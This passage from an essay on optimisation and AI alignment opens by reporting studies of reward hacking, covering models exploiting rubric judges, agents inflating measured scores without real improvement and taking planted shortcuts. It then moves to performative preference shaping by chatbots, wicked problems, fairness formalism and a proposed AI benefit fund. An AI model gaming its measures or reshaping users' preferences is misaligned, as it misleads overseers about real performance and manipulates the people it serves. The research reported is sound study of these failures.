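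More human data delays the peak only slightly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise that gain by only about 40 per cent. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit this result.

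Newer models show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions. A cheap AI judge marked each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric), and a stronger judge from another company marked answers every 20 steps without affecting the training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge has biases too, but a fixed bias can't explain why its score fell while the cheap judge's rose.

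Optimising a measure can leave a model worse than it was before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training raised a small Qwen3 model's score on the kind of criteria it trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by doctors from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt, including one against burying the advice to seek care in a long text. On writing tasks, however, two AI judges that were not shown the rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

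These experiments used small models, but larger models that work as agents also exploit measures, at rates that depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured an exploit rate of 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In 84 per cent of *SpecBench* (2026) evaluations on one set of coding tasks, the same model raised its measured score without any real improvement. Across the models in that study, the gap between measured and real success grew from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate.

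A simple warning may not be enough to stop AI agents from taking shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Agents took them in more than half of the runs, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models began to cheat around the time their real performance levelled off or dropped, so agents may be most likely to cheat when they can no longer improve honestly.

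### A target that moves

A measure can also drift because using it changes the people it measures. For example, if a lender uses software to predict credit risk, customers may rearrange their finances to look safer (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict.

The obvious response is to retrain on fresh data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model *stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining may settle on such a model, but it need not be a good one, because a different model might do better once people had reacted to it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable model can even be the worst one available. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that other things also change at the same time. The managers of a fund may therefore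 not know how much of a shift they caused.

People's preferences can also change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term *performative target shift* for cases where an AI system influences the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, people who constantly deal with AI agents may become more willing to let them act alone.

The benefit fund could do this through its payments alone. Suppose recipients compare each dividend with the previous year's, and their satisfaction is 5, plus one point for every $100 increase or minus one for every $100 decrease. If the fund pays $1,000 every year, satisfaction is 5 from the second year on. If it starts at $500 and adds $100 a year, satisfaction is 6. Over five years the steady dividend pays each person $5,000 and the rising one $3,500, so a fund that maximised satisfaction from the second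 year on would choose the one that pays $1,500 less.

It could also persuade people to expect less, perhaps through the chatbot that answers their questions. Recipients who came to believe that $500 was all they were owed might be sincerely content with it. The managers would then have to decide whether to go by what people wanted before they used the chatbot or what they want now. Another survey can't settle this, because it would only record preferences the chatbot had helped to produce.

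Even the way a question is worded can change people's answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures give the same information. Kanwal and Tran don't conclude that shaping preferences is always wrong, since schools and health campaigns do it on purpose. They would ask whether people endorse the change on reflection and whether manipulation produced it.

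A fund that influences its recipients learns less from them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In its worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. Current recipients might adjust to a low dividend and report that they are happy, while people who gave up on claiming it are never surveyed.

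### Data for distant readers

A satisfaction score loses information before anyone tries to raise it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Limits of Data* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024) that whoever designs data has to remove whatever only makes sense locally, so that people who have never met can collect it, compare it and add it up.

Nguyen's example is grading, where he gives each student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. In the comments he can focus on prose for a student who wants to be a journalist, or on practical ethics for a nursing student, and he can refer to hours of class discussion. A dean or an employer would find these comments hard to use. The letter grade is easy to pass on and average because it leaves out this detail and context.

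This matters more when an institution uses the data to define success. Nguyen recounts the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's criticism of a US State Department report that judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by how many traffickers they convicted. A country that reduced poverty would probably have less trafficking, so it would convict fewer people and score worse. Nguyen also worries about *value capture*, in which people adopt the metric as their own goal, as when academics aim for citations instead of understanding.

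In the fund's survey, a score of 6 might come from someone whose payment arrived late or from someone who could not find out why the fund refused her claim. The managers could add a comment box, but an average leaves the comments out. Language models can now summarise thousands of comments, which weakens the argument that written answers can't be aggregated. But someone still has to decide what the summary should cover, and a claims officer who knows the family would read the same comment differently. Nguyen wants institutions to keep using data, because it helps to expose bias and corruption, and to balance it with the judgement of local experts. He accepts that their judgement can also be biased or corrupt.

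### Better measures, early stopping, audits and revision

Choosing a better measure often helps, as it did when the makers of the health-risk software stopped relying on cost alone. People have to judge which measure is better, but the rest is still optimisation. Adding up many measures is still optimisation too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the rubric had many criteria, and a model could make up for missing the one that mattered by collecting easy points elsewhere. The paper then grouped the criteria, counted a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, and added conditions that would void a group. The score on the doctors' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

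Yang and colleagues varied the measure by ignoring a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step. On science questions, this raised the score the stronger judge gave the largest model late in training by 6 to 7 points, but that score was still more than 16 points below its peak.

Early stopping limits optimisation without replacing it. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the model move away from its starting point roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of preference data. The fund has no such rule. Its managers should stop at the third row of the table, where speed and review are equal, but they see only speed, and satisfaction is still rising at that point. To know when to stop, they need to find out about review, which they aren't measuring.

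That is the purpose of an audit. An automated audit, like the stronger judge, is another measure. It cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much as the cheap judge, and it would become a target itself if developers kept choosing whichever model scored best on it. Officials can bring back human judgement by re-examining a random sample of cases, as they could for wrongful refusals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes *hold-out sets*, groups of people whom the system leaves alone. Engineers can retrain the model on these people's outcomes, which its own influence hasn't biased. The fund couldn't fairly withhold dividends from a hold-out group, but it could stop its chatbot from talking to them about what they should expect.

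Frequent revision has the best theoretical support. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an objective to a contract that both sides know is incomplete and expect to renegotiate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can guarantee improvement if people keep choosing a measure that includes the things they care about most at that moment. The guarantee also requires that the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world too much between revisions, and lets people change its objective. If the system can also leave everything outside the current measure unchanged, repeated revisions lead to the best possible state. If it might waste resources, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

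Automatic retraining on new survey data isn't revision in this sense, because it changes the model but keeps the measure. Somebody has to notice that careful review has become scarce while satisfaction is still rising. A claims officer or a refused applicant is more likely to notice this than a manager who reads the average.

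## Who decides the objective, and by what procedure

Suppose a claims officer tells the benefit fund's managers that officials no longer review refusals carefully, and asks them to measure this as well as satisfaction. The managers refuse because satisfaction is rising. Optimisation can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what to optimise.

### Wicked problems

In the 1960s, American officials tried to manage government programmes by stating goals and measuring results, with few successes. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) blamed the kind of problem the officials faced. A *tame* problem has a clear task and a clear test of success, like solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. They called nearly all public policy problems *wicked*, meaning tricky or stubborn rather than immoral.

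Rittel and Webber argued that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and gave poverty as an example. If we blame a weak regional economy, we will look for investment. If we blame a lack of skills, we will look at schools, and if we blame poor health, at clinics. Each description already contains a remedy, so nobody can finish describing the problem before starting to solve it. But to build an optimisation model, we must first describe the problem as a set of options, constraints and a measure of performance. Rittel and Webber called setting these up "the wicked part of the problem", and thought it very likely mattered more than the search for the best option.

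A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. Gradient descent can stop when the slope reaches zero, but planners working on poverty stop because they run out of time, money or patience. They also can't prove that they have listed every option. To reduce street crime, for example, a city could hire more police, disarm the police or repeal some of the laws people break. Different groups will judge the results by different values. Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to talk about "optimal solutions" to social problems without first imposing severe qualifications.

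Rittel and Webber give adjusting a tax rate as an example of a wicked problem, and Zheng and colleagues gave that task to a neural network. The network found good rates, but only after the researchers had chosen the simulated economy, the taxpayers' possible responses and two measures of success.

### The formalism trap

Computer scientists who study fairness have met the same difficulty. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a *formalism trap*, the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a social concept such as fairness.

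Suppose a company hires 50 of its 100 male applicants and 35 of its 100 female applicants. Women's hiring rate is 70 per cent of men's, which is below the 80 per cent guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An engineer can easily write "at least 80 per cent" as a constraint, but in law a lower ratio is only the start of the dispute. The company can try to show that its hiring test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can then try to show that the company refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. The company may therefore win despite the low ratio. Equal hiring rates would not protect it if it rejected even one woman because she is a woman.

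Selbst and colleagues add that people keep contesting what counts as discrimination, and that courts, legislatures and campaigns change the answer, so anyone who fixes one definition in code takes a side. They also warn against moving a fairness method from one setting to another, since even two courts may have different concerns. Rittel and Webber gave a similar warning about cities copying San Francisco's subway.

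### Taming part of a problem

Rittel and Webber objected to taming a wicked problem "prematurely", which suggests there may be a right time to do it. They also accepted that operations research methods work once people have made the most important decisions.

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is a poor match. A kidney exchange can use a computer to look for swaps, in which two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor, and find the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. This is an ordinary optimisation problem, but people first had to decide that patients may swap donors and may not buy kidneys. They can also reconsider what to maximise, for instance by giving priority to patients who have waited longest.

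Some of the ten properties Rittel and Webber listed are also matters of degree. They wrote that every attempt counts, because nobody can build a freeway just to see how it works. But a fund can change its dividend next year or try a new claims form in one office.

One objection to gradual improvement is that success on a small problem can make a larger one harder to fix. Computerising an office may cut its costs while making its structure harder to change, partly because it gives new power to whoever controls the information. The fund's survey could have this effect, because the more smoothly it runs, the less reason its managers have to ask what it leaves out. Taming part of a problem therefore seems reasonable only if someone outside that part can reopen it.

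### The decision variable

That raises the question of who should be able to reopen it. Laufer and colleagues argue that optimisation avoids this question because of the way it defines a decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every optimisation problem has a decision variable, so writing one down assumes that a particular person or body controls the options.
2. The calculation compares only the options with one another.
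3. The answer therefore can't show whether that person or body should be in control.

Suppose a city's planning office can approve a data centre of any size up to 100 megawatts, and calculates that 60 is best. The neighbours think they should decide, not the office. The office could give more weight to noise and get 40 instead, but this wouldn't address their complaint.

Defenders of optimisation can reply that we should make the choice of decision-maker part of the optimisation problem. Practitioners of *mechanism design*, a branch of economics, do this by comparing the results that different sets of rules would produce when people follow their own interests, and then choosing the rules under which people will act.

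Suppose the data centre is worth 10 to its owners. There is a 60 per cent chance that the noise will cost the neighbours 5 and a 40 per cent chance that it will cost them 15, and only the neighbours know which.

| Rule | When the owners build | Owners' expected gain | Neighbours' expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owners decide | Always | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| The neighbours decide | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
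| The owners may build if the neighbours accept a payment of 6 | When the noise costs 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

The payment rule gives the highest total that any rule could achieve, because the neighbours accept the money only when building does more good than harm. The calculation also compares three ways of allocating control. So the argument from the decision variable shows only that no optimisation problem can settle whether the person who set it up was entitled to do so. It leaves open whether optimisation can help decide who should choose.

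### Choosing the standard for rules

The designer in this example chose to maximise the total. Any payment between 5 and 10 gives the same total of 3, so maximising it doesn't determine which payment is right. At 6 the owners get most of the gain, and at 9 the neighbours do. The Nash product would split the gain equally, with a payment of 7.5, but the owners can ask why anybody should use the Nash product. The neighbours might object that their sleep isn't for sale. People who live beside the gas plant that powers the data centre might ask why they aren't in the table.

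Somebody therefore has to choose the standard for judging rules. If we design a procedure for choosing that standard, somebody has to choose the standard for judging the procedure, and so on without end.

A regress like this is vicious if nobody can take one step without first completing all the others. That would be true here if a decision bound people only when someone had proved that the rule behind it was best, by a standard that someone had also proved best. Constitutions suggest that decisions can bind people without such proof. Under Article V of the US Constitution, an amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the states ratify it, which now means 38 of 50, though nobody has shown that 38 is a better threshold than 35. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a legal system rests on a basic rule for identifying the law, and that this rule exists because officials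 follow it, not because a higher rule makes it valid.

The US Constitution didn't follow the existing amendment rule. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to a change, but the Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Its authority came from people's acceptance, though this claim to authority is weakened by the fact that enslaved people and nearly all women had no say. Later amendments, adopted through Article V, extended the vote to many of the people it had excluded.

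We can't always end the regress by picking a rule that would choose itself, because more than one rule may pass that test. Suppose 60 per cent of a council's members want to decide things by simple majority, and 40 per cent want to require two-thirds. If the council now uses simple majority, a motion to switch gets 40 per cent and fails. If it now requires two-thirds, a motion to switch gets 60 per cent and also fails. Each rule would choose itself, so the council will keep whichever it started with.

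Institutions can therefore function despite the regress, because they can work under an amendment rule that people accept without proof. The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the rule's authority comes from its score, because they must still explain who chose the scoring.

### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than for the true moral principles for AI. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this view in *A Matter of Principle?*, where they propose aligning AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. They reject the common alternatives, such as following people's intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, because these give too little guidance when several parties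 have claims on a system and neglect the need to justify the system to the people it affects.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) supports a similar view and compares the process to democracy. It argues that the principles should come from fair social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them. Current methods do badly by this standard. In a paper summarised by the research group MINT in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all fail to make AI's answers to morally controversial questions politically legitimate.

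Even good principles produced by a fair process may leave a lot undecided. Suppose a medical chatbot must be honest and must avoid alarming patients, and a patient asks about a worrying test result. If developers train the model on people's choices between answers, those annotators decide which principle matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares them to judges, who also apply abstract principles that conflict, but argues that annotators have too much discretion and face too little scrutiny. The comparison seems apt because it shows what more scrutiny could involve. Judges usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them.

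*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that many of these judgements appear only when people use the model. An auditor who checks a fixed collection of stored answers can miss a failure if the model's own answers differ from the stored ones. A process that ends once the principles are written would therefore end too early.

Großmann agrees that fair principles are a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but thinks this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Suppose a government picks 100 citizens by lottery to write the principles. Someone still has to decide who enters the lottery, who briefs the citizens, whether 51 votes are enough, and whether people in other countries get a say.

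This is the same regress, and the reply from constitutions partly works here too. Moving the problem from outcomes to procedures can help if people agree more about procedures, as bidders at an auction do. But people may not agree on a procedure when they can predict its result. Companies might prefer a panel of experts, and displaced workers a referendum, because each group expects to win that way.

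Letting experts or voters decide doesn't avoid the difficulty. Rittel and Webber thought that handing wicked problems to experts begged the question, because the answers always depend on values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, doubt that either expert rule or pure democracy is enough. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with institutional safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

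### Contracts that institutions complete

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, take contract law as their model. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing it all down is expensive, and a court may be unable to check whether some conditions were met.

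Contracts work despite being incomplete because other institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It will knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk round the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it either, because she knows what her employer would object to and what a court would hold her responsible for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect objectives to be incomplete, and should work on giving AI systems access to the norms and institutions that complete a contract.

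So an objective doesn't need to cover every case, provided that the system can tell when a case isn't covered and someone can settle it. But the comparison with contracts has limits. A system that predicts what a court would decide has no more right to decide than the forecaster who predicts the commissioners' votes. Contracts also bind only the people who sign them. The neighbours of a data centre didn't sign anything, so a system that faithfully completes its contract with the owners may still treat the neighbours badly.

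### Information, principals and institutions

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains why even a perfect objective might not be enough. He starts from the economics of delegation, in which a *principal*, such as an employer, asks an agent to act for her. Delegation to an AI system can then go wrong in three ways:

- *Objectives.* The system pursues a poor proxy for the goal.
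- *Information.* The principal can't check what the system is doing.
- *Principals.* Several people have a stake in the system, and it serves some of them at the expense of others.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others, and can make another worse. For example, police software trained on past arrests uses a biased proxy for crime, the bias is hard to see from outside, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, in which institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

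Mechanism design can handle hidden information very well, but it doesn't help with the choice of principals. In the data-centre example, the payment rule got the best result even though only the neighbours knew the cost of the noise. The rule worked only because the neighbours had a right to refuse, and the designer had already decided whose gains to count.

The institutions may need fixing too. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a system that perfectly follows a company's intentions will do harm if the company's goals are harmful. They describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a social media platform, then advertising views, then quarterly revenue. A better objective for the recommendation software won't last long if the company still needs the revenue. They want to align AI systems and institutions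 at the same time.

Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preferences with *thick models of value*, which would also record why people want things. A preference ranking can't distinguish someone who puts her career first out of ambition from someone who does it under pressure, and it makes a dispute about free speech look like a difference in taste. A thick model would separate lasting values from addictions and passing fads. They describe this work as still mostly theoretical and say it favours no particular vision of a good life. But someone has to decide whether hours of scrolling reflect a value or an addiction, and a user who enjoys scrolling might want a say in that. Edelman and colleagues also complain, with good reason, that democratic correction takes years or decades while technology changes quickly.

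### Sanders's fund

The payment schedule is one of the parts of Sanders's U.S. Senate bill that look fairly tame. Each year's payout depends on the fund's average value in that year alone, so any lasting fall in valuations would soon cut the payment in the same proportion. Such payments can vary widely. According to the bill's findings, Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023. If valuations fell by 30 per cent, averaging over five years would make the first year's cut about $60 a person instead of $310, but the fund would be paying out 6.7 per cent of its reduced value. An economist could search for the averaging period that keeps payments steadiest while limiting the risk of draining the fund.

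Choosing a portfolio is another standard optimisation problem. The fund would start with only shares in AI companies, and the textbook advice would be to reduce risk by selling some and buying other assets. But selling shares also means giving up votes. If the fund sold a tenth of its stake in a company, its share of the votes would fall from 50 to 45 per cent, and the other shareholders could outvote it. Nobody can work out whether the lower risk is worth the lost votes without knowing how the commissioners would use them.

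The payment schedule depends on the commissioners too. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so much of the cash would probably have to come from company dividends. Growing companies often pay small dividends or none, and the decision to pay more belongs to their boards, which the commission would help elect.

| Question | What someone could optimise | Who would decide under the bill |
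|---|---|---|
| How much to pay out each year | Steady payments that don't drain the fund | Congress, up to the 5 per cent limit |
| Whether to pay cash or fund services | A social welfare function | Congress |
| Which shares to hold | Risk and return | The commission |
| How to vote on a new data centre | A weighted sum of the five goals | The commission, which has no set weights |
| Who sits on the commission | No agreed measure | The president and the Senate, from congressional leaders' lists |

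The appointment rules partly take the place of weights. One seat is for a representative of labour, one for public safety or national security, and one for someone who has managed a public fund. These match the commission's goals of worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency. Two more seats require experience in AI and in privacy. No seat is reserved for an expert on the environment or on competition, although environmental sustainability and fair competition are also among the goals. Any commissioner could still care about them.

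The Senate majority leader would draw up four of the seven lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. Bernie Sanders's Senate office calls the names bipartisan, but one party can hold both posts and so draw up every list. The leaders would have to consult the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees for five of the lists, and the limit of four commissioners from one party would still apply.

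The bill covers review in the least detail. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects that companies or shareholders could challenge the share transfer as unconstitutional. Someone who lives beside a data centre might instead complain that the commission gave too little weight to the noise. General administrative law might let her sue, but the commission wouldn't have to publish the reasons for its votes, so she might not know what to challenge. She could also ask Congress to change the commission's goals through an ordinary law, or wait for new commissioners, who would serve five-year terms.
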